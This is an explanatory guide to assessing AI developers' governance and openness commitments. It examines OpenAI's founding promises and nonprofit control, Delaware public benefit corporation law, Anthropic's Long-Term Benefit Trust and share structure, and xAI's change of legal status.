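# How to Judge the Governance and Openness Commitments of AI Developers: OpenAI and Its Peers in Practice

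## What AI developers promise and how a promise can be checked

AI developers are the companies and laboratories that build general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its competitors Anthropic, Google and Meta. They make promises about who will control the company, what principles it will follow, how much of its technology outsiders may take and use, what it will disclose, and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. A commitment is any such public or legal statement that a developer will or will not do a particular thing.

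These statements matter because the law still regulates little of what they cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, counts twelve companies that published or updated a policy on managing the risks of more capable models in 2025. It describes such efforts as largely voluntary, with a few legal regimes starting to require some practices. Outsiders who want to know whether a developer keeps its promises therefore have to do much of the checking themselves, starting with how the promises are worded. OpenAI is the best-documented case. It started in 2015 as a nonprofit with openness in its name and has since restructured. Tax filings, a public quarrel among its founders and dealings with state officials have made an unusual amount of its paperwork public.

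### Models, weights and release

A model is software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In training, a developer feeds text, images or other data through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the output is wrong. These strengths, stored as numbers, are called weights. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and most of the resulting value is in the weights, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A finished product is a system that includes more than a model. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, content filters and web access.

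Release means giving people outside the company access to a model, and the forms of access differ a great deal. Google kept its Flamingo model entirely to itself. Midjourney lets people use its image generator only through its own application. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' programs send requests to a model whose weights stay private. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have released some open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A few projects also release the training data and code, as BigScience did with its model BLOOM.

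A company can close an API at any time, but it cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded, so a developer that has released a model's weights as promised has kept that promise for good. Releasing weights also carries risks, because users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model more easily than from one offered through an API, and can run it where nobody monitors them.

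A company can be open about more than its models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Most promises fit under four headings: research (the company publishes its methods), models (outsiders can obtain them), risks (the company reports what its tests found and what went wrong) and decisions (outsiders can learn what it plans and who decided). Openness under one heading implies little about the others. Meta, for instance, released the weights of its Llama models but withheld the training code and attached a restrictive licence.

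Even a generous release may leave people with little they can use. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, argue that release determines only whether the parts of a system are available, while access in practice also depends on resources, technical skill and usefulness. For example, a university department might download a model's weights but be unable to afford to run the model.

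### What OpenAI promised in December 2015

OpenAI introduced itself on December 11, 2015, in a post by Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, its research director. OpenAI (2015) described a nonprofit that would "build value for everyone rather than shareholders", with $1 billion in funding commitments from backers who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk. It said that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and that "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world". OpenAI also undertook to "freely collaborate" with other institutions and expected to work with companies on research and deployment.

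OpenAI's post promises less than the organisation's name suggests. It contains no commitment to release models, report risks or make the organisation's decisions public. Higginbotham (2015), reporting for Fortune the same day, went further than the post by saying that "any advances will be made publicly available". Years later, after falling out with Musk, OpenAI published an email in which Sutskever had told him that "Open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". The exchange is decent evidence of what two founders understood in private, but it doesn't help a member of the public who had only the post to go on.

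Other documents from the same months make the promise in weaker and stronger forms. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, signed three days before the post and later filed with California's charity registry in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), says the corporation will "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Its application for tax exemption, dated September 2016, went further. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, an Associated Press story, OpenAI told the tax authority that it would regularly release its research results on its website and share its software under open source licences. It added that it "intends to retain the ownership of any intellectual property it develops". That fits a little awkwardly with the promise to share patents with the world, though an owner can license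 a patent for free.

The text of the post has also changed. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) and *Introducing OpenAI* (Durusau, 2015), which both copied the post on the day it was published, include the belief that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". By June 2026, OpenAI's page had only "as possible", with the original date and no note of an edit. Dropping "safely" makes the aspiration bolder, if anything, and the reason may be trivial. But anyone checking a promise should use a dated copy rather than the developer's current page.

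### Five kinds of commitment

Promises are easier to check when sorted by what would count as keeping them. Some concern legal structure, such as who appoints the directors, what purpose they must serve, and where the assets go if the organisation closes. These can be checked against certificates of incorporation, bylaws and signed agreements. For example, OpenAI irrevocably dedicated its property to its charitable purposes in its 2015 certificate.

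Stated principles, such as OpenAI's founding post and its 2018 Charter, are looser. A developer can rewrite them without asking anyone, so the way to check them is to compare versions. For example, the mission statement in OpenAI's early tax filings included a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", which is a promise of openness about decisions. Fortune (2026) found that statement in the filings for 2016 and 2017, and the programmer Simon Willison noticed that the line about sharing was gone in 2018.

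Commitments to release models are the easiest to verify, because anyone can check whether the weights are available for download. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. Commitments to disclose information are harder to verify. A developer may promise to publish a system card (a report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards), describe its training data or report incidents, and it must keep that promise again for every model. An outsider can see that a document exists but often cannot tell what the developer left out.

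The last kind of promise is a set of rules for dangerous abilities. Developers set these out in safety frameworks, which are written policies on which abilities they test for, such as help with building biological weapons, and what they must do when a model has them. These rules probably matter most and are the hardest to check from outside, because developers apply them inside the company before release, when following them may be expensive.

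### Seeing is not the same as demanding an answer

Transparency means that others can see what a developer does, while accountability means that someone in particular can demand an answer and impose a consequence. People often use the words interchangeably, which benefits developers because publishing a document is easier than answering to someone.

The standard account of accountability comes from the study of government. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is a specific person or body such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, though none need have been imposed yet. Bovens was explicit that transparency alone falls short of this, because information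 released to everyone may not be scrutinised by any particular forum.

In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) applies the same scheme to AI and illustrates it with the Magna Carta of 1215. Clause 61 set up a forum of twenty-five barons. Any four could take a complaint to the king and claim redress, and if he refused, the twenty-five could enforce the charter by force of arms. Kun argues that there is no accountability without a sanction. He notes that carmakers submit to inspection because the law requires it, and makers of network equipment submit to testing because customers would not buy incompatible devices. In his judgement, neither legal nor market pressure is yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable.

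Bovens preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" in defining accountability so as to include an ombudsman who cannot fine anyone, and he was willing to count damage to a reputation. A newspaper can therefore be a forum for holding an AI company accountable, but a weak one, because the company can decline to answer and the damage to its reputation lasts only as long as readers care. A voluntary system card gives the public information, but it becomes part of an accountability arrangement only when somebody with power over the developer can ask why a test is missing and act on the reply. Accountability can also exist with very little public transparency, as when a regulator questions a company in confidence.

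### Six questions for any commitment

Bovens' definition covers the parties to a commitment and the consequence. To check whether a developer has kept its word, a reader also needs to know what it had to do and when. Together, these points give six questions.

1. Who owes it?
2. To whom?
3. What act does it require?
4. By when?
5. What evidence would show a breach?
6. Who can change it, and who can enforce it?

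Take the sentence from the 2015 post about publishing and patents. It holds two promises, and they do not fare equally.

OpenAI clearly owes the promise about patents, since it calls them "our patents". The promise about publishing has no clear owner, because someone unnamed will encourage the researchers, who owe nothing themselves. Even "our" became less clear once the nonprofit had a for-profit subsidiary, because it then mattered which of the two held the intellectual property. The only stated recipient is "the world", in the half of the sentence about patents. A promise to everyone gives no one in particular the standing to ask about it, so the sentence fails the second question.

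The publishing promise fails on the act, because it requires only encouragement. OpenAI could publish nothing for a year and still keep the promise, provided that managers kept urging people to publish. "Shared" is a stronger word, but it could mean a free licence, a promise not to sue, or just letting people read the patent, which they can do anyway because patent offices publish applications after 18 months. Neither half of the sentence gives a date or an interval, so it also fails the fourth question.

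The patent promise is easier to check than the publishing promise. To show a breach of the publishing promise, an outsider would need internal evidence, such as an instruction to keep results secret, whereas patents are public records. The IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) counted eleven OpenAI patents and applications published that year and found the company pursuing highly accelerated grants, so the "if any" in the patent promise no longer applies. In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI further pledges to use its patents only defensively, so long as the other party does not bring or threaten a claim against it or "engage in activities that harm us or our users". (The page bears the date February 4, 2025, but Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) dates the pledge to October 11, 2024.) Whether this amounts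 to sharing is debatable. The pledge gives other developers some freedom to use the inventions, but the condition is so vague that OpenAI could dispute whether it was met in almost any quarrel. Still, an unprovoked infringement suit would be good evidence of a breach.

OpenAI can edit its own post whenever it likes, and the missing "safely" shows that the text has changed. Nobody outside OpenAI has an evident right to enforce the sentence. Even the later pledge may not be enforceable. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge*, noted that it isn't clear whether the pledge has any legal backing. The certificate of incorporation is a firmer document, but under the original bylaws the directors were also the corporation's only members, so the people bound by its purposes held the votes on amending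 it.

The sentence fails on recipient, deadline and enforcement. It is fairly clear about who owes the patents and partly clear about what would count as breaking that half of the promise. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its word, and the wording is so loose that it would be hard to break. The looseness has a reasonable defence, since the post was partly a recruiting notice, addressed to "the best in the field", and OpenAI could not have known what it would one day have to share. But if we accept that defence, we should credit the sentence only as an aspiration.

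OpenAI made a quite different commitment ten years later. When it restructured, it agreed with the California Attorney General (2025) that the board of its for-profit company must consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The clause specifies who must act and what they must do, and the other party to the agreement is a state official. It remains weak on evidence, because outsiders cannot easily observe what directors consider. The six questions also do not measure ambition, so a developer could pass them all with a trivial promise, such as publishing one blog post by a set date.

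The best order for the checks follows from the sixth question. Legal form comes first because it settles who can enforce anything else. For OpenAI, this check includes whether the nonprofit really controls the company. The stated principles and their earlier versions come next, followed by what the developer has released, what it has disclosed, and how its conduct compares with its safety framework. Employees and outside assessors can fill some of the gaps in the company's own documents. Regulators and courts come last because they need something to act on.

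## Identify the legal form and who can enforce its purpose

A developer's legal form determines who picks its directors, whom they must serve, and who can sue if they neglect the company's purpose. The certificate of incorporation is one source for this information, and a company that sells shares to the public must also disclose much of it in filings with the securities regulator.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

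| Form | Example | Who picks the directors | Whom they must serve | Who can sue over the public purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Alphabet | Shareholders | The company and its shareholders | Nobody, as there is no such purpose |
| Founder-controlled corporation | Meta | In effect, Mark Zuckerberg | The company and its shareholders | Nobody, as there is no such purpose |
| PBC | The form that OpenAI Group and Anthropic build on | Shareholders, unless the certificate gives the choice to someone else | Shareholders, people affected and the stated purpose, in balance | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
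| PBC with a trust | Anthropic | The trust picks most, the founders the rest | As for any PBC | As for any PBC |
| Nonprofit | Ai2, EleutherAI | Usually the existing directors | The charitable purpose | Mainly the state attorney general |
| Public project | Apertus | The government, through a supervisory board | A public mandate | In practice nobody, though parliament can intervene |

### Companies without a public purpose, and projects without shareholders

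Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study for the AI Now Institute, classes Google's parent company, Alphabet, as a traditional for-profit corporation. Its laboratory, Google DeepMind, gives its mission on a web page as to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", but that statement gives nobody a right to sue. Courts let directors judge what is good for a company in the long run, so Alphabet's directors may spend money on safety, but they don't have to. Alphabet is somewhat unusual in that its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each and together have about half the votes.

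Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta by the same means, so the other shareholders cannot replace a director he wants to keep. Founder control can protect an expensive commitment from impatient investors, but it also lets one person drop the commitment.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, and EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that became a nonprofit in 2023, have no shareholders, so nobody can buy control of them. Their assets must remain dedicated to charitable purposes. State attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing those purposes, but they also oversee thousands of other charities. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the 2025 language model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, and no company owns it. These institutions answer to the federal government. Parliament can question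 them or cut their budget, but a citizen would be unlikely to succeed in suing ETH for keeping its next model closed.

### Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI Group, OpenAI's for-profit company, are both Delaware companies, so the rules that matter most are in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. Under § 365, the board must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate. The section does not weight or rank the three. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

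This standard is easy to meet. Suppose a board reads its safety team's objections to a new model but still releases the model a month early to match a competitor. The directors have done their duty if none of them had a personal stake in the outcome and some sensible person could have agreed with their decision. Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself count as a personal stake in how they strike the balance.

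Directors also owe no duty to the people the purpose is meant to help. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", but being one of the intended beneficiaries does not give anyone the right to sue. If a shareholder sued and won, a court could order the board to act differently, but the directors would probably pay no damages. Unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise, failing to balance the three interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, and Delaware lets companies exempt their directors from damages for most other failings.

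The reporting duty in § 366 is similarly mild. At least every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement of its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of how well it met the objectives. The board chooses the objectives and the standards. The company need not publish the statement or have anyone outside check it, unless its certificate or bylaws require that.

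A company can stop being a PBC through an ordinary amendment to its certificate. The board proposes the amendment and a majority of the voting stock approves it, unless the certificate requires more, so the certificate is worth checking for stricter terms. Before 2020, a company needed the approval of two-thirds of its voting stock to become a PBC, under the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019). The current code sets no such supermajority for becoming a PBC or for ceasing to be one.

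The balancing duty does better on the six questions than OpenAI's founding post, because it is clear who owes the duty and who can enforce it. But the duty requires directors to weigh interests in their heads, and the main evidence that they have done so is a report they write themselves.

### How large a stake it takes to sue

Only shareholders who own enough stock on the day they sue can bring a case over the balancing duty. Section 367 sets the minimum at 2% of the outstanding shares or, for a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Shareholders can pool their holdings to reach the minimum.

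Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 shows how much this matters. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), private investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, and its initial public offering (IPO) price valued it at about $1.5 trillion.

In May, a shareholder would have needed a stake of $19.3 billion, or 2% of $965 billion, to sue. The offering price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, which raised 2% to about $30 billion, but a $2 million stake was now enough. At $83 a share, that is 24,097 shares, or roughly one part in 750,000 of the company. These percentages are approximate because the $1.5 trillion figure includes shares that Anthropic has yet to issue. Forty people with $50,000 each could now sue together, when six months earlier only a very large investor could have. If the stock fell to $40, the same plaintiffs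 would need 50,000 shares.

For any listed PBC worth more than $100 million, the $2 million rule is the easier one to meet. Going public therefore makes it far easier to sue over a company's purpose, even though people usually worry that stock markets threaten a company's mission. It doesn't make the case easier to win, and the plaintiffs will be investors, who may well think the company gives its mission too much weight.

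### When xAI stopped being a benefit corporation

xAI, Elon Musk's company that makes the chatbot Grok, started in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the form. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its social and environmental impact each year and to publish a report.

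xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) in May 2024, according to Nevada secretary of state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which drew on reporting by CNBC. xAI's own lawyers still called it a PBC in a lawsuit in May 2025, but the state's records should settle the matter, because a company's filings determine its legal form. xAI did not announce the change, which it made while Musk was suing OpenAI.

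xAI's merger with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in early 2026 therefore removed no public-benefit duty, because xAI had already been without one for well over a year. The merger did change who is in charge. SpaceX's directors now oversee the AI business, and they serve an ordinary for-profit corporation. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public that June, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) notes, so its public shareholders now have a stake in Grok too, without any stated public purpose to hold the directors to.

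### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

PBC directors may weigh the public's interests, but shareholders normally elect them and can replace any who weigh those interests too heavily. Anthropic's remedy is a trust that elects directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) presents it as an adjustment to the PBC form, in which a special class of shares, Class T, lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees, whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in Anthropic, and a phase-in tied to dates and the amount of money raised.

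By October 2026 the trust could fill four of the seven seats on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), examines the charter as amended that September and notes that one of those four seats had been empty since May, when the director Jay Kreps resigned. That left three directors from the trust and three from other shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break a tie. For about five months, then, the trust was entitled to a majority of the seats but held only half of the filled ones.

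This could happen again. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, describes the trust's directors as a majority of the board's "authorized members", a count that includes empty seats. Anyone checking the trust's power should therefore count the directors in office as well as the seats.

The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four in office when Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that the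 trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. That description seems fair, but it is less obviously a criticism, since the trustees' main task is to pick directors and they can take technical advice.

It is less clear how much the trust can stop. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes an opaque trust that can halt company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic denies in the S-1 that the trust has any authority over daily management or strategy. The two accounts are consistent if the trust acts through its directors. The September charter required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and loops presumes that the warning is meant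 to give the trust's directors time to block them.

### Who can change or override the trust

loops found nothing in the September charter that would let shareholders overrule the trust. Converting its Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's own consent. Any way to dismantle it from outside had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. An earlier charter apparently let holders of 85% of the voting power change the trust's terms. That number comes from Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), a machine-checked summary, which is thin support for such an important detail.

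Anthropic's IPO changed the balance of voting power. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked its shareholders to give the seven founders collective voting control of most corporate matters. The resulting single Class F share belongs to a company the founders own. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of every director the trust does not pick, and issuing new stock cannot dilute it. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

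The trust is well protected from outside investors but much less so from insiders. It has some protection from the founders acting alone. For example, their 50.1% could supply the votes to drop public benefit corporation status under Delaware's default rule, but the board would first have to propose it, and the trust elects most of the board.

The trust probably couldn't sue over the balancing duty, though, because its one share has no economic rights, is nowhere near 2% of the stock, and would be hard to value at $2 million. Its main power is to remove the directors it elected. The founders don't have this problem, since each also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price.

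### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic warns in its S-1 that buyers of its Class A shares, which carry one vote each, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. The founders' ordinary shares make up about 9% of the company, based on figures in Lichtenberg's account, but their single special share outvotes everyone else. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The special share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

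KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters story, describes what comes after that. The board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. If the trust's stock passes to someone not bound by the mission, directors must still follow the certificate's public benefit provisions. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and need not have an independent nominating committee. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. An executive therefore helps choose board candidates under a structure meant to make the board more independent of investors.

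The governance terms date from the October filing. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's first amendment, on November 2, added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety. Revenue was $17.0 billion, and an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter had become a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic had also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing. An investor reading both documents would learn that shareholders cannot force the company to put profit first, and that it will still need a great deal of money.

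### Why mission-protecting structures hold or give way

Lévesque examines that tension by comparing Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have similar missions but different legal forms, and by comparing OpenAI with itself as its form changed. The study describes each company's structure, assesses what the companies did, and considers how outsiders could enforce their missions. Lévesque concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market", resolving any conflict in favour of financial interest.

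The mechanism she proposes is cost: training and running AI models is so expensive that developers must keep raising money, whatever purpose is written in their certificates. Her figures for Anthropic include a $13 billion funding round in September 2025 and an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. She also claims, more cautiously, that it is unclear whether any of the three has the right incentives to put humanity first when doing so would hurt its finances.

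The cautious claim is easier to accept. Alphabet pays for much of its AI from a very profitable advertising business, so the need to raise money cannot explain its conduct in the same way. Three companies in one market are also a small sample. If all three acted on financial incentives, that would show that no legal form was strong enough to stop them, but a weaker form might still have failed sooner or more completely. Nonprofit and public developers offer a useful contrast and partly support her argument, because Ai2 and the Apertus team have kept their forms while building much smaller models than the leading companies.

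Anthropic's finances give mixed evidence about how much it depends on its investors. Mowshowitz calculated in October that the company had $131 billion on hand and had generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year, which suggests it does not depend heavily on them. But its computing commitments are nearly seven times that cash. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to ask shareholders for patience during its first years on the market.

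The companies argue that the right people are in charge and that the structure keeps them there. In the S-1, Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Amodei said at the listing that an obsession with safety was part of the company's "DNA from the start". Claims about character are hard to check, but the IPO is some evidence on Anthropic's side. The company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares whose holders cannot win a vote, so a developer can evidently raise enormous sums without handing over control. Such terms are fairly common, since Lichtenberg cites data showing that 41% of American IPOs in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Investors still have a softer influence, because a falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money again and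 reduces the value of employees' stock.

Legal scholars disagree about whether a mission's guardians should be so secure. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and governance risks* summarises a paper arguing that letting investors override insulated directors limits the harm those directors can do to investors, but also makes them less effective at pursuing safety. Anthropic's new arrangement still involves this trade-off, but founders and employees now hold the power to override. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, the law professor Roberto Tallarita discussed the filing with Frazier (2026) as an experiment in corporate governance, which is an apt description for a company of this size that has been public for only a few weeks.

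Others are more worried about enforcement. ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (2024) treats AI companies' unusual structures as tentative private answers to a problem that government must play a crucial role in solving. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, an article on the IPO, argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". Delaware law supports both arguments because it gives no rights to anyone who isn't a shareholder.

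A more difficult objection is that these structures guard against the wrong people. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, argues that AI companies have limited the power of shareholders, although other groups around a company may threaten its mission more. OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 fits this argument well. Its nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned four days later, after what Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, describes as an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left. OpenAI's employees didn't need a vote to reverse the decision, but Anthropic has given its employees a vote, and many of them own stock whose value would depend on what they decided.

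## Test whether OpenAI's nonprofit controls the company

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff and investors overturned a decision that its board had the legal right to make. Checking whether the nonprofit controls the company therefore means reading the documents to learn what powers it has, then looking for times when it has used them. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns roughly a quarter of the company and appoints all of its directors, which gives it less control than it had in 2019.

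### The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019 because donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted. Outsiders could invest in the subsidiary, but the nonprofit managed it, and the subsidiary's operating agreement put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

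OpenAI capped what investors could earn. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could collect up to $1 billion, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The cap was meant for the case where OpenAI became extremely profitable, and it would cost investors nothing otherwise.

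In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, an advocacy coalition that had campaigned against the company's plans, puts the nonprofit's ordinary stake in this period at about 2%, on top of its right to the profits above the caps. The nonprofit also had the right to govern AGI. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no rights to AGI technology, so the nonprofit could in principle have kept AGI off the market.

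### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, who resigned as OpenAI's president the same day. Microsoft then offered to hire both men and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Altman soon returned as chief executive. Of the four directors who had voted him out, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

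The board had full legal power, but using it nearly left the nonprofit in control of a company with no staff. The directors made things worse by giving staff almost no reasons, so the outcome may reflect those four people as much as the structure. The episode also didn't test the nonprofit's power over safety. A law firm's review for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety.

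### The plan OpenAI dropped and the deal it made

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a separate charity working on health care, education and science, with a stake reported at about $30 billion. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company changed course after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

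OpenAI did not concede that the law had required this. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) wrote that many of the legal arguments in a petition against its plans "collapse under a fair account of the facts". But the two officials supervise charities in the states where OpenAI is incorporated and based, and an objection from either could have delayed the deal for years.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
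|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The nonprofit | A PBC | A PBC whose directors the nonprofit appoints |
| What comes first | The mission | At best, a balance of mission and profit | The mission on safety and security, a balance on everything else |
| The nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About $30 billion | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The PBC | The PBC, subject to the nonprofit's powers over safety |

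The recapitalization, which replaced the old profit rights with shares in OpenAI Group, closed on October 28, 2025. The Foundation received 26%, Microsoft has 27%, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%, according to Fortune. Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) valued the Foundation's shares at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company is worth about $500 billion.

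Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, while OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or the verified arrival of AGI, whichever comes first. Not For Private Gain points out that Microsoft's broader rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI. The nonprofit can therefore no longer choose to withhold AGI from its biggest partner on principle.

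Whether the nonprofit got a fair price depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Suppose the old caps had entitled investors to a total of $1 trillion. (The real total is unknown because OpenAI never disclosed the details of its caps.) If the company eventually paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received almost nothing under the old terms but would get $130 billion from a 26% stake. If it paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the old terms but would get $1.3 trillion under the new ones. With this assumed cap, the new terms give the nonprofit more only if the total payout is below about $1.35 trillion.

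The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The warrant recovers part of what the Foundation gave up, but it also rewards the Foundation for rapid growth. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the Foundation's decisions about releasing models.

### What the Foundation's shares let it do

Fortune described the Foundation as having ceded "74% control", but that confuses ownership with control. The Foundation's power over the board comes from a special class of stock, Class N, and would be the same if it owned 5% of the company. Under the signed memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General, the holder of Class N alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written consent to:

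- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- change the mission in its certificate of incorporation
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other stock that votes on directors, with an exception for some Class B shares
- amend its certificate or bylaws in a way that singles out Class N for worse treatment

These protections guard against the Foundation losing control, but they don't give it a say in running the business. The company can set its budget, lobby against a bill or sign a contract with the Pentagon without asking the Foundation. Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit's board could dismiss the company's chief executive directly, as it did in 2023. Now the Foundation would have to ask the company's directors to do it, and replace them if they refused.

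The Foundation also shares the power to remove directors. Other shareholders can dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, though they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes are proportional to ownership, the Foundation's 26% is less than the third it would need to block such a vote alone. The holders of the other 74% could remove a director if about nine-tenths of their votes supported it. They would need Microsoft, since without it they have only 47%. On a board of nine they could remove three directors in a year, but the Foundation would choose the replacements, so investors could remove individual directors without being able to take over the board.

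The Foundation can also give up its Class N stock, and the memorandum leaves that decision to the Foundation's own board. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, which gives the state time to go to court but no power to veto the change.

### The rule on safety and the committee that applies it

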